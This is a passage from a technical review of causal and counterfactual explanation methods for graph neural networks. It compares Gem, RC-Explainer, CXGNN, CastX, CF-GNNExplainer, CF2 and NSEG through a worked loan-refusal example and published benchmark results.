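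| Edges deleted | Score | Probability of refusal | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.405 | |
| $a$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.405 |
| $b$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 | +0.288 |
| $c$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 | +0.288 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 1 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |

Deleting $b$ or $c$ raises the loss by $\ln(4/3)$, or about 0.288, so Gem counts both edges as causes of the refusal. Deleting $a$ lowers the loss by about 0.405, so that edge had made the refusal less likely.

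Gem's formula uses the true label, and the table assumes that refusing $v$ was correct. If $v$ would have repaid, the true label is "grant" and the signs reverse. Deleting $b$ then lowers the loss by 0.405, so the contact who helped cause the refusal gets a negative score. Someone explaining a mistaken decision should therefore use the model's own prediction instead of the true label.

### From edge scores to an explanation

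Lin and colleagues use the scores to order a second pass through the edges, starting with the least useful. They do this rather than simply keep the highest-scoring edges because edges in a graph depend on one another. The software deletes each edge in turn and recalculates the loss. If the loss does not rise, the edge stays deleted. If it does rise, the software restores the edge and records the increase as the edge's weight. At the end, it keeps the $K$ edges with the largest weights.

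On the loan graph, the second pass gives a different answer from the table. The software deletes $a$ first, which reduces the loss to 0. It then tries deleting $b$, which leaves only $c$. The refusal is still certain and the loss is still 0, so $b$ stays out too. Whether $c$ is kept depends on the model's output for an applicant with no contacts. The explanation therefore contains at most one edge, although the first pass gave $b$ and $c$ equal scores.

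The second pass can also apply graph rules, which reflect what people expect an explanation to look like. For molecules, Lin and colleagues require the remaining edges to be connected, because chemists explain mutagenicity by functional groups such as the nitro group. They consider this rule unnecessary for graphs of cells in tumour tissue. Such rules make explanations easier to read but restrict what the method can find. If a model relies on two distant parts of a molecule, an explainer that must return one connected piece cannot report both.

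The final step is to train a generator, a small GNN that learns to predict these results so that new cases can be explained without deleting edges. It computes a vector for every node and gives each edge a weight that depends on how well the vectors at its two ends match. For node classification, its input includes each node's distance from the node whose prediction is being explained. Unlike PGExplainer, the generator does not require the original model's internal states, so Gem works for someone who can only submit graphs to the model and read its outputs.

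Lin and colleagues measured accuracy by giving the GNN only the explanation and checking its prediction. On BA-Shapes, the network with planted houses, five-edge explanations from Gem scored 93.4%, compared with 82.4% for GNNExplainer and 71.9% for PGExplainer. The paper's headline gain of 30% is the relative improvement over PGExplainer; over GNNExplainer, it is about 13%.

On real molecules, Gem had little advantage. With 15 edges, Gem scored 66.3% on the mutagenicity data and GNNExplainer 67.1%. With 30 edges, the figures were 83.4% and 80.9%. The average molecule in that dataset has only 30 edges, so even the smaller explanations often contained half the molecule. Much of the error seems to come from the generator, because the explanations it learned from, which came directly from deletions, scored 90.7% at 15 edges.

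Once its generator was ready, Gem took 0.5 milliseconds per case on BA-Shapes, compared with 6.7 for PGExplainer and 265.2 for GNNExplainer. The deletions for 1,000 training molecules took another 90 seconds, but they only need to be done once.

### Edges that act together

The last row of the loan table shows the main weakness of deleting one edge at a time. Deleting $b$ and deleting $c$ each raise the loss by 0.288, but deleting both makes it infinite, because the model is then certain to grant the loan. Adding up the separate effects would miss this. In the molecule with two nitro groups, deleting any one bond changes almost nothing, because either group is enough for the prediction. Gem's second pass catches some of these cases, but its generator still assumes that edges enter the explanation independently of one another.

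Wang and colleagues designed their method, the Reinforced Causal Explainer (RC-Explainer), for this problem. It adds edges one at a time to an empty explanation. If $G_{k-1}$ is the explanation so far and $\hat{y}$ the model's prediction, the effect of adding edge $e_k$ is

$$A(e_k \mid G_{k-1}) = p(\hat{y} \mid G)\, \ln \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid G_{k-1} \cup \{e_k\})}{p(\hat{y} \mid G_{k-1})}.$$

Suppose the explanation of the refusal contains the edge to $b$, so that refusal is certain. Adding the edge to $c$ leaves it certain, so the effect of $c$ is 0. Adding the edge to $a$ instead would halve the probability of refusal, for an effect of −0.46. The method therefore treats $c$ as redundant once $b$ is included. However, it would have treated $b$ as redundant if it had started with $c$, and the applicant could have got the loan by losing either contact.

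This happens because an edge's causal effect depends on which other edges are present. The edge to $c$ raises the probability of refusal by 1/2 if only $a$ is present, by 1/6 if both $a$ and $b$ are present, and not at all if only $b$ is present. Gem measures the effect with every other edge in place, whereas RC-Explainer measures it with only the edges already chosen. Both are real effects on the model. SubgraphX's Shapley values average over many sets of other edges, which avoids choosing one set but makes the result harder to interpret.

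Trying every edge at every step would take too long on large graphs, so Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose which edge to add next. Its reward for each edge is the edge's causal effect, plus 1 if the explanation so far leads the GNN to the original prediction and minus 1 if it does not. After training on many graphs, the program can explain new ones.

Wang and colleagues tested how often the GNN repeated its prediction when it saw only the top 10% of edges:

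| Dataset | RC-Explainer | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 0.986 | 0.868 (CXPlain) |
| Reddit (discussion networks) | 0.472 | 0.300 (PGM-Explainer) |
| Visual Genome (objects in images) | 0.976 | 0.894 (Grad-CAM) |

PGM-Explainer fits a probabilistic model to the results of random changes, and Grad-CAM is a gradient method. RC-Explainer's gains are large, but part of its training reward is for recovering the prediction from a small subgraph, which is also what the test measures. Over a range of explanation sizes, Grad-CAM did slightly better than RC-Explainer on Visual Genome, with 0.917 against 0.901. Wang and colleagues suggest that the objects' appearance matters more in that dataset than how they are connected.

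RC-Explainer did less well in another of their tests, which compared the edge rankings for the trained GNN with those for a copy with random weights. An explanation of what a model has learned should change a great deal between the two. On Reddit, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.465 for RC-Explainer and only 0.040 for GNNExplainer. Wang and colleagues count this as a pass for RC-Explainer, but it suggests that a good part of its ranking came from the shape of the graph or from the explainer itself. RC-Explainer was also slow on the Reddit graphs, which have almost 600 edges on average, taking about 35 times as long per graph as on molecules.

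### CXGNN's causal model of the graph

Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, consider Gem and RC-Explainer inspired by causality but not causal. Their own method, CXGNN, uses a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that specifies which other variables determine it. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged.

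CXGNN builds such a model around one node at a time. The variables are the labels of that node and of all nodes within two steps, plus random hidden variables for unmeasured influences. The equations are also unknown, so CXGNN approximates each with a small neural network trained on the node's label. It then intervenes on the neighbours within this model and averages the effects on the central node. Behnam and Wang call this average the node's expressivity. For labels of 0 and 1, it is the probability that the central node's label is 1. CXGNN repeats this for every node in the graph and returns the neighbourhood of the node with the highest expressivity.

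Behnam and Wang tested the method on graphs with a planted pattern attached to a random network or a tree. The table gives the percentage of 500 test graphs in which each explainer returned exactly the planted pattern. OrphicX, another causality-inspired method, looks for causal factors in the vectors that represent a graph.

| Explainer | Network + house | Network + grid | Network + cycle | Tree + house | Tree + cycle | Tree + grid |
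|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| RC-Explainer | 100 | 0 | 49.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OrphicX | 39.0 | 43.0 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 21.0 | 33.0 |
| CXGNN | 100 | 44.0 | 67.6 | 99.4 | 61.2 | 46.0 |

At least one of these results cannot be right as reported. For trees with houses, Behnam and Wang also report that, on average, 61.67% of the nodes CXGNN chooses belong to the house. If 99.4% of the explanations matched the house exactly, that average would be at least 99.4%.

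The results on real molecules raise a similar problem. CXGNN's match rates, 67% for benzene rings and 75% for a task about fluoride and carbonyl groups, appear to come from a looser test that accepts any part of the correct answer that is at least 60% of its size. The other methods scored between 0 and 5.5%, and it is unclear whether those scores come from the same test.

### Whether Granger-style scores are causal

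Behnam and Wang object to Gem on the grounds that Granger causality can only establish that one variable helps to predict another, not which one is the cause. That is a fair criticism of Granger's method as economists use it. Schwab and Karlen note that the method assumes that the data include every relevant variable and that the cause comes before the effect. In general, observational data alone cannot verify these assumptions.

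Gem deletes an edge and runs the model again instead of only observing it. The computation graph contains everything the model uses, so no relevant variable is missing. The direction of causation is also certain, because changing the output cannot add or delete an edge. Gem's loss difference is therefore a causal effect on the model's loss, even though its name comes from a weaker concept.

The objection is stronger against Gem's generator. When it explains a new graph, it uses patterns in earlier graphs to predict which edges would have mattered, without deleting any edges or running the original model. Like any learned association, this prediction can be wrong. Users who need a measured effect are better off deleting the edges themselves, which Lin and colleagues allow for when the true labels are available.

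CXGNN does worse on the same test. Its published algorithms never run the GNN they are supposed to explain. Instead, they intervene inside a second model, which learns from the node labels, so two GNNs that learned quite different rules from the same labelled graphs could receive identical explanations.

In the synthetic tests, a node's label is 1 if it belongs to the planted pattern and 0 otherwise. CXGNN therefore trains on the correct answer, so its high match rates are weak evidence that it can discover causes.

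The causal claim also depends on assumptions about the graph. Behnam and Wang acknowledge that causal relationships cannot be recovered from observed inputs and labels alone, so they take the structure of their causal model from the graph's edges. But an edge in a payment network or a molecule does not mean that one node's label determines another's. Behnam and Wang also assume that every graph divides into a causal part and an irrelevant remainder, and concede that the method may fail where this is false.

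### Averaging over a cohort with CastX

*CastX* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticizes individual effects for a different reason, their instability. In one of its molecules, a carbon–carbon bond has an individual effect of 0.35, although there is no chemical reason to think the bond matters. CastX therefore averages an edge's effect across a cohort, which gives only 0.03 for this bond.

CastX creates its "cohort" from a single graph, rather than from different molecules or applicants. It copies the graph and randomly adds or removes a few edges in each copy, while roughly preserving features such as connectivity. A program trained by reinforcement learning then prunes the original graph one edge at a time. The program is rewarded for pruning edges whose removal has little average effect and penalised when the effect varies widely across the copies.

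CastX also runs a permutation test on each candidate edge. It averages the model's outputs on all the copies, with and without the edge, and calculates the difference between the two averages. It then shuffles the outputs into two random groups many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the original one. CastX keeps the edge if the p-value is below 0.1.

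When the GNN received only 20% of the edges, CastX recovered 99% of predictions on the mutagenicity data, 49% on Reddit and 79% on Visual Genome. Yu and colleagues quote gains of 10.92% on mutagenicity and 17.03% on Reddit, but the best competing methods reached 96% and 48%. Replacing the cohort average with the individual effect lowered the results by two to four percentage points. When they randomly added or removed 10% of the edges on Visual Genome, CastX's overall accuracy fell by only about 1%.

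Averaging makes the estimate steadier, but by less than it might seem. If each copy's effect has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, Yu and colleagues derive the variance of the average over $n$ copies as

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

Slightly altered copies of one graph are likely to give similar effects. If the effects from ten copies have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, their average still has 91% of the variance of a single effect.

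The average effect of a deletion can also differ from its effect in a particular graph. Take two altered copies of the loan graph, one without the edge to $a$ and one without the edge to $c$. Deleting $b$ lowers the probability of refusal by 0 in the first copy and by 1/2 in the second, an average of 1/4. In $v$'s real graph the effect is 1/6, with no sampling error, because the model always gives the same output for the same graph. An average over similar graphs is useful for finding edges that matter reliably, but an applicant who asks about one decision needs the individual effect.

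The p-values need care for the same reason. The software sets the number of copies, and with enough of them even a tiny average effect becomes statistically significant. The choice of threshold also affects which edges remain. In the molecule that Yu and colleagues work through, CastX stops pruning at a nitrogen–oxygen bond with a p-value of 0.076. It would have removed that bond at the more common threshold of 0.05. Yu and colleagues describe no correction for testing many edges. In a molecule with 30 edges and no real effects, about three edges would have p-values below 0.1 on average.

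### Two ways to remove an edge

All these methods except CXGNN compare the model's output with and without an edge. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish two ways of removing it. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, and the model recalculates everything that depends on the remaining edges, such as neighbour counts or attention weights. Message suppression leaves the edge in the graph but sets the message along it to zero, so the other edges keep their old weights.

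In the loan example, the choice changes the decision:

| Edges removed | Score after structural deletion | Score after message suppression |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 (refusal) | 0 (refusal) |
| $b$ | 1/2 (loan) | 1/3 (refusal) |
| $b$ and $c$ | 1 (loan) | 1/3 (refusal) |

If the lender deletes $b$ from the graph, the mean covers two people and $v$ gets the loan. If the lender only suppresses the message from $b$, the mean still covers three people, and nothing changes because the message was already 0. Gem's score for $b$ would then be 0 instead of 0.288, and neither bad contact would count as a cause of the refusal.

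Structural deletion shows what the model would have decided if $v$ had never dealt with $b$, which an applicant would usually want to know. Suppression shows whether the content of $b$'s message affected the score, which might help a developer trace information through the network. Di Mauro and colleagues consider neither intervention correct in general. Both can also put the model in conditions that did not occur in training.

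They prove that the two interventions always give the same output if every layer of the GNN meets two conditions:

- **The aggregation absorbs zeros.** Adding a message of zero never changes the result. This is true of a sum, but not of a mean, because the extra message still counts in the denominator.
- **The weights do not depend on which edges exist.** Removing one edge must leave the weights of the others unchanged.

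The final prediction must also depend only on the nodes' final states. The proof goes layer by layer. If the node states are equal before a layer, the surviving messages are equal too, and the two conditions ensure that they add up to the same result.

A GIN meets both conditions because it takes a plain sum of the neighbours' states. A GCN fails the second condition. If $a$ has no contacts other than $v$, deleting $b$ raises the weight of $a$'s record from 0.35 to $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41, while suppressing the message from $b$ leaves it at 0.35. In the first layer, the two interventions differ only through such changes in the weights of the surviving edges. Attention networks also fail the second condition, because their weights must add up to 1.

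### How much the choice matters in trained models

Di Mauro and colleagues then tested whether this affects the evaluation of explainers. They made two versions of integrated gradients for edges, one based on structural deletion and one on message suppression. Each version ranked the edges of a graph. They removed up to half of the edges from the top of each ranking, using both kinds of removal, and measured how far the model's raw score for its predicted class fell. Plotting this fall against the share of edges removed, from 0 to 0.5, gives a curve, and a larger area under it means that the score fell more. Let $F_{SM}$ be that area for a ranking built with structural deletion and tested with message suppression, and similarly for the other combinations. The quantity of interest is

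$$D = (F_{SS} - F_{MS}) + (F_{MM} - F_{SM}).$$

A positive $D$ means that the rankings do better, on balance, when the test uses the same kind of removal as the explainer.

The experiment covered nine datasets and three types of GNN: GIN, GCN and GATv2, a later version of the graph attention network. For each combination, Di Mauro and colleagues trained 40 models with two to five layers. The GINs served as a control, since the theory predicts no difference for them. The largest difference for the GINs was about 0.000009, which is rounding error.

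For the other two types, 11 combinations of dataset and model were usable, and $D$ was clearly positive in 10 of them. In nine, each ranking did better on the test that used its own kind of removal. With a GCN trained on BACE, a set of drug-like molecules, the structural ranking led by 0.484 under structural deletion, but the suppression ranking led by 0.353 under message suppression. Running only one of these tests could therefore make either ranking look better, depending on which test was chosen.

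The exception was a GCN on graphs with planted houses and cycles, where $D$ was −0.263 with a 95% interval from −0.561 to 0.064. A GNN treats an undirected edge as two directed ones, and the main test removed them separately. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both together, $D$ was positive in all 11 combinations. The evidence is limited to whole-graph classification, and the three usable GATv2 models were all trained on molecules, so the size of the effect on a lending network is unknown.

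The pattern was weaker for GNNExplainer. Each version did best on its own test in only four of the 11 combinations, and repeated runs on the same graph often produced quite different rankings. The standard implementation of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library, applies the edge mask to the finished messages, as in message suppression. With the loan model, the masked score would then be $\omega_a/3$ instead of $\omega_a/(\omega_a + \omega_b + \omega_c)$. The weights of $b$ and $c$ would not affect the prediction, so the size penalty would push both towards zero. The explanation would therefore leave out $b$ and $c$, the two contacts whose removal from the graph would have got $v$ the loan.

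This also affects comparisons between explainers. By their formulas, Gem, RC-Explainer and CastX all use structural deletion, so a test that deletes edges gives them an advantage over software that suppresses messages. Wang and colleagues' results on molecules should be largely free of this problem because they used a GIN. Lin and colleagues tested Gem on GCNs, where this advantage could account for part of the difference. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend that papers state which kind of removal they used and which output they measured, and that they report results for both kinds when the question doesn't determine which to use.

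## Necessary, sufficient and counterfactual explanations

Deleting an edge and rerunning the model shows whether the prediction depended on that edge, given all the others. To test whether the edge could have produced the prediction by itself, one has to keep it and delete everything else. Explainers published since 2021 search for subgraphs that pass one or both of these tests. Some look for a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the graph that would alter the prediction.

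### Necessity and sufficiency in the loan example

Let $\hat y(G)$ be the label the model predicts for graph $G$. A subgraph $S$ is necessary if $\hat y(G \setminus S) \neq \hat y(G)$, and sufficient if $\hat y(S) = \hat y(G)$. The table shows the results of both tests for the refusal of $v$. The tests use structural deletion, so the mean covers only the remaining contacts.

| Edges | Score without them | Necessary | Score with only them | Sufficient |
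|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 1/2 (loan) | Yes | 0 (refusal) | Yes |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0 (refusal) | No | 1/2 (loan) | No |
| $b$ and $c$ | 1 (loan) | Yes | 0 (refusal) | Yes |

The edge to $b$ passes both tests, but the pair $a$ and $b$ fails both. This could not happen if "necessary" and "sufficient" had their ordinary logical meanings. In that sense, $b$ is not necessary for a refusal, because $c$ alone also leads to one, and it is not sufficient, because $a$ and $b$ together lead to a loan. The tests only cover two situations, one with all the other edges in place and one with none of them.

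An edge can also pass one test and fail the other. Suppose $v$ has a fourth contact, $d$, who also failed to repay. The score is now 1/4, and deleting $b$ raises it only to 1/3, so $b$ is no longer necessary. It is still sufficient, because $b$ alone gives a score of 0. In this model, necessary contacts are always sufficient, because removing them can lift the mean to 1/2 or more only if they average less than 1/2 themselves. Necessity without sufficiency is common in molecules, however, where breaking one bond of a nitro group may change a "mutagenic" prediction that the bond could not have produced alone.

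### Finding the fewest deletions

Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, search for the smallest set of deletions that changes a node's label. Their method works as follows:

1. Every edge in the computation graph gets an adjustable weight. All the weights start out equal and high enough to keep every edge.
2. The software rounds each weight to 0 or 1, deletes the edges at 0 and runs the unchanged GNN on the rest, which we can call $\bar G$.
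3. If the label has changed, the software saves $\bar G$, unless it has already found a solution with fewer deletions.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and the cycle repeats up to 500 times.

The loss that guides the adjustments is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(\bar G) = \hat y(G)\big] \, \log p(\hat y \mid \bar G) + \beta \, d(G, \bar G),$$

where $p(\hat y \mid \bar G)$ is the probability of the original label and $d$ is the number of deleted edges. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 while the label is unchanged and 0 afterwards. The first term therefore pushes the original label's probability down until the label changes, and the second discourages unnecessary deletions. Unlike GNNExplainer, the method does not need the user to choose the size of the explanation.

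Lucic and colleagues tested the method on three networks with planted patterns. They reported "fidelity" as the share of nodes whose label did not change, so lower values are better, unlike with Fid+. The table instead gives the share of nodes whose label changed.

| | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed by CF-GNNExplainer | 79% | 93% | 61% |
| Average number of deletions | 2.09 | 1.47 | 2.39 |
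| Explanations that deleted only edges in the pattern | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| Labels changed by deleting GNNExplainer's subgraph | 45% | 65% | 18% |
| Average number of deletions by random search | 4.70 | 9.06 | 503.31 |

Random search changed the label of every node, though it often deleted far more edges than necessary. Every node therefore had a set of deletions that would change its label, but CF-GNNExplainer's search failed to find one for 39% of BA-Shapes nodes.

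The search can also miss the smallest explanation. In the loan example, the edges to $b$ and $c$ start with equal weights and have the same effect on the score, so their gradients are identical at every step. The search can therefore only delete both edges or neither, although deleting one would be enough.

Deleting edges cannot change some labels. An applicant whose only contacts are $b$ and $c$ has a score of 0, and deleting either contact leaves it at 0. The applicant would need two new contacts with good records to reach 1/2. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) shows why CF-GNNExplainer cannot propose new edges. CF-GNNExplainer multiplies each weight $P_{ij}$ by the adjacency entry $A_{ij}$, so the gradient for $P_{ij}$ contains the factor $A_{ij}$. That factor is 0 for every missing edge, so the weight never changes. The paper's method, XPlore, can both add and delete edges.

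### Combining both tests in CF²

An explainer that aims only at sufficiency may include superfluous edges. One that aims only at necessity may return a fragment of the real reason. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, therefore put both conditions into one objective. Their method, CF², fits an edge mask $M$ by minimising

$$\|M\|_1 + \lambda \big( \alpha L_f + (1 - \alpha) L_c \big),$$

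$$L_f = \max\big(0,\; \gamma + p_2(S) - p_1(S)\big), \qquad L_c = \max\big(0,\; \gamma + p_1(G \setminus S) - p_2(G \setminus S)\big).$$

$p_1$ is the probability of the original label, and $p_2$ is that of the most probable other label. $L_f$ is zero if $p_1$ exceeds $p_2$ by at least the margin $\gamma$ when the model is given only $S$. $L_c$ is zero if $p_2$ exceeds $p_1$ by at least $\gamma$ when $S$ is removed. The term $\|M\|_1$ is a size penalty like GNNExplainer's. Tan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and $\alpha$ to 0.6, which gives sufficiency slightly more weight. A second mask can select node features in the same way.

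The margin affects which explanation CF² selects in the loan example. If $S$ contains only $b$, the refusal is certain with $S$ alone, so $L_f$ is 0. But without $b$, refusal and approval both have probability 1/2, so $L_c$ is 0.5 and the total is $1 + 0.2\lambda$. If $S$ contains both $b$ and $c$, both losses are 0 and the total is 2. CF² therefore selects both bad contacts whenever $\lambda$ is above 5, and Tan and colleagues used values from 20 to 1,000. This explains the refusal of $v$ more fully than $b$ alone.

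The difference between the two aims is large for molecules. Tan and colleagues kept only the molecules from the mutagenicity data in which a nitro group on a benzene ring perfectly predicts the label, then measured how often each explanation passed each test.

| Method | Necessary | Sufficient | Average edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 71.8% | 97.4% | 15.0 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96.3% | 7.5% | 7.7 |
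| Gem | 83.0% | 76.4% | 15.0 |
| CF² | 97.4% | 100% | 15.0 |

Removing the parts of the molecule that CF-GNNExplainer selected nearly always changed the prediction, but those parts were rarely enough to reproduce it. CF² did well on both tests, as expected, since it optimises for both. Its lead was smaller when explanations were compared with the planted or chemically known answers, which is a more independent check. On the same molecules, CF² had an F1 score (which combines precision and coverage) of 72.6, against 68.9 for GNNExplainer.

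Tan and colleagues also propose the two percentages as a substitute for known answers. On all three datasets with known answers, ranking the explainers by the combined percentages gave the same order as ranking them by F1. That is encouraging, but each ranking contained only four methods.

### Pearl's probabilities of causation

Tan and colleagues call their two percentages the probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency, after concepts that the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined for causes in general. Pearl's definitions are different. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write $x$ for the event that a possible cause is present and $y$ for the event that the outcome occurs, with a prime for "not". The term $y_x$ means that the outcome would occur if one intervened to make the cause present. The three probabilities are

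$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y), \qquad PS = P(y_x \mid x', y'), \qquad PNS = P(y_x, y'_{x'}).$$

For a toxin and a disease, PN is the probability that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure. PS is the probability that someone who was unexposed and healthy would have fallen ill if exposed. PNS is the share of the whole population who would fall ill if exposed and stay healthy if not.

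We can observe only one of the two outcomes for each person, so data usually give only a range for probabilities such as PNS. Suppose that exposure is random, and that 60% of exposed people and 20% of unexposed people fall ill. Tian and Pearl's bounds then put PNS between 0.4 and 0.6. The exposure must harm at least 40% of people to produce the difference in illness rates, and it must harm more if it also protects some people. If it never protects anyone, which is called monotonicity, PNS is exactly 0.4 and PN is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. These figures follow from the illness rates only if exposure is random or we can correct for its not being random.

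### How NSEG estimates a lower bound

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, apply PNS to explanations. The cause is now the event that the model's input is exactly the subgraph $S$. Its absence means that the input is some other subgraph, $\bar S$. Their method, NSEG, maximises a lower bound on PNS:

$$PNS(S) \;\geq\; \max\big\{0,\; P(Y_S = \hat y) + P(Y_{\bar S} \neq \hat y) - 1\big\}.$$

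The bound holds because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must occur together with probability at least equal to the excess. If $S$ gives the original label with probability 0.9 and the alternatives give a different label with probability 0.8, both must hold with probability at least 0.7. Under monotonicity, the bound equals PNS.

For edges, the bound is $f(S) - \mathbb{E}[f(\bar S)]$, the original label's probability on $S$ minus its average probability on the alternatives. Software can compute both probabilities by setting the model's input, so non-random exposure is not a problem. But someone has to decide how likely each alternative is, and without prior knowledge, Cai and colleagues assume that all of them are equally likely.

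Taken literally, this assumption removes necessity from the objective. If there are $K$ possible subgraphs and their probabilities for the original label add up to $T$, the bound before the cut-off at 0 is

$$f(S) - \frac{T - f(S)}{K - 1} = \frac{K f(S) - T}{K - 1}.$$

Since $K$ and $T$ are the same for every candidate, the subgraph with the highest $f(S)$, which is the most sufficient one, always has the highest bound. In the loan example, with the empty graph excluded, the bound is 7/18 for $b$ alone, $c$ alone and the two together.

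In practice, NSEG's software instead samples alternatives close to the complement of $S$, the graph with $S$ removed, and adds random noise to the edge weights. Ignoring the noise, $b$ gets $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$, while $b$ and $c$ together get $1 - 0 = 1$. This does reward necessity, but through a sampling rule that Cai and colleagues describe as heuristic.

Explaining edges and node features together requires a further assumption about how to weight alternatives that differ from $S$ in their edges, their features or both. Cai and colleagues give each case a weight of 1/3. They also treat the GNN's output as the probability of an outcome, even though a trained GNN normally gives the same output for the same graph. The resulting figure depends on all these choices.

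Cai and colleagues measured how often the explanations were necessary and how often they were sufficient. The table gives the harmonic mean of the two rates, as a percentage, with the masks rounded to 0 or 1. MSRC_21 is a dataset of graphs made from images.

| Method | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid | Mutagenicity | MSRC_21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 33.2 | 46.0 | 31.7 | 3.7 | 12.7 |
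| CF² | 43.7 | 43.0 | 48.8 | 97.9 | 64.2 |
| NSEG (edges only) | 86.9 | 39.3 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 78.8 |

NSEG did best of the three on four datasets, but GNNExplainer beat it on MSRC_21 with 92.6. On Tree-Cycles, the version of NSEG that also selects features scored 100 with fractional masks but 35 after the masks were rounded.

CF-GNNExplainer's result on molecules is hard to believe because removing its explanations changed 3% of the labels here, but 96% in Tan and colleagues' test on a filtered version of the same data. The filter probably doesn't explain such a large gap, so the two teams may have run or interpreted the method differently.

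### Comparing explainers that can add edges

Several newer explainers can both add and delete edges, but their developers mostly compared them with older methods that only delete. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, September 2026) compares them with one another. It covers six explainers, seven datasets for classifying whole graphs and four for classifying nodes.

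Three of the newer methods borrow from image generation. D4Explainer uses a diffusion model, RSGG-CE trains a generator to produce graphs that pass for members of another class, and GIST adapts a technique for transferring style between pictures. GCFExplainer looks for counterfactual graphs that apply to many inputs at once. CF² and CF-GNNExplainer represent the methods that only make deletions. The study's simple baseline, "Random", tries combinations of up to two deletions and two additions until the label changes or time runs out.

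The study uses these measures, along with running time:

- **Validity** is the share of cases in which the explainer changes the label.
- **Size** is the number of edges added or deleted.
- **Fidelity** is the fall in the original label's probability.
- **Minimality** is the share of subsets of the edits that leave the label unchanged. A low value means that some of the edits were unnecessary.
- **Motif proximity** is the share of edits that touch the planted pattern, where there is one.

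The table shows the results for BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain.

| Explainer | Validity | Size | Minimality | Seconds per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.65 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 43.4 |
| GCFExplainer | 1.00 | 16.82 | 0.67 | 11.4 |
| CF² | 0.22 | 2.05 | 0.89 | 1.6 |
| D4Explainer | 0.90 | 10.49 | 0.73 | 6.9 |
| RSGG-CE | 0.34 | 4.67 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
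| GIST | 0.38 | 27.95 | 0.70 | 0.1 |

The average molecule in this dataset has only 25 bonds, so GIST typically made more edits than the molecule had bonds. GCFExplainer always succeeded, but its changes were too extensive to explain much about the original molecule. The sizes and minimality scores cover only successful cases, which makes CF² look better than it was, since it failed on 78% of the molecules. The simple baseline found counterfactuals of at most four edits for 65% of the molecules. RSGG-CE can also add edges but succeeded on only 34%, so it must have missed many small counterfactuals.

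No explainer scored best on every measure. On the dataset with four planted patterns, RSGG-CE changed every label, but only 27% of its edits touched the pattern that determined the class. CF² changed only 61% of the labels, but 97% of its edits touched that pattern.

Older methods held up better in node classification. CF-GNNExplainer changed every label on BA-Shapes and on two citation networks, with fewer than three deletions on average, but changed only 39% of them on Tree-Cycles. Lucic and colleagues had found a lower success rate on BA-Shapes (61%) than on Tree-Cycles (79%). Success evidently depends on the trained model or the settings, so results from one model don't reliably predict those from another.

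For a single decision about a person with few connections, exhaustive search may be best. A computation graph with 20 edges has only 210 possible sets of one or two deletions. Running the model on all of them is feasible and guarantees that no smaller set than the one reported would change the prediction.

### Making the edited graph realistic

A graph's predicted label is easier to change if the edited graph doesn't have to resemble the real data. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) uses link prediction to try to keep edited graphs realistic. Its method, DR-CFGNN, first uses SubgraphX to find the part of the graph that supports the current label and deletes some of the edges in that part. A second model, which has learned what graphs of each class look like, then proposes new edges that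 would complete a pattern typical of the desired class.

On BBBP, this changed 81% of the labels with an average of three edits. On the synthetic datasets, 87% to 98% of the edits touched the planted pattern. The explanations were also fairly stable. After slight random changes to the molecules, the proposed edits had an overlap of 0.79 with the earlier ones (1 means identical), compared with 0.04 for RSGG-CE. But the paper reports that none of the methods for explaining individual cases was consistently robust to such noise.

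Explainers can still produce impossible molecules. Carbon normally forms four bonds, but nothing in an adjacency matrix prevents an explainer from adding a fifth, and the GNN will label the resulting graph anyway. DR-CFGNN lets developers mark impossible edges as negative examples when they train the second model. This makes such edges less likely but does not forbid them, so a strict check of the finished molecule would be safer. Neither study by Villia and colleagues measured how many edited molecules were chemically possible.

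### When several changes are equally small

Besides deleting $b$ or $c$, $v$ could get the loan by adding one contact with a good record, which raises the score to 2/4. All of these are single edits, and in a large network there may be thousands of people whom $v$ could add. An explainer that returns one counterfactual chooses arbitrarily among these edits.

People may not realise this. In *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed ten people explanations of predictions in a citation network. The more the prediction changed when part of the graph was missing, the more readily participants accepted that part as an important factor. Liu and colleagues warn that such a part may be neither the only cause nor the true one. The study was small, but it supports the worry that an applicant who hears only about $b$ will overlook $c$. Listing all the smallest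 deletions would prevent this oversight, and for $v$ there are only two.

### Explaining a refusal and advising the applicant

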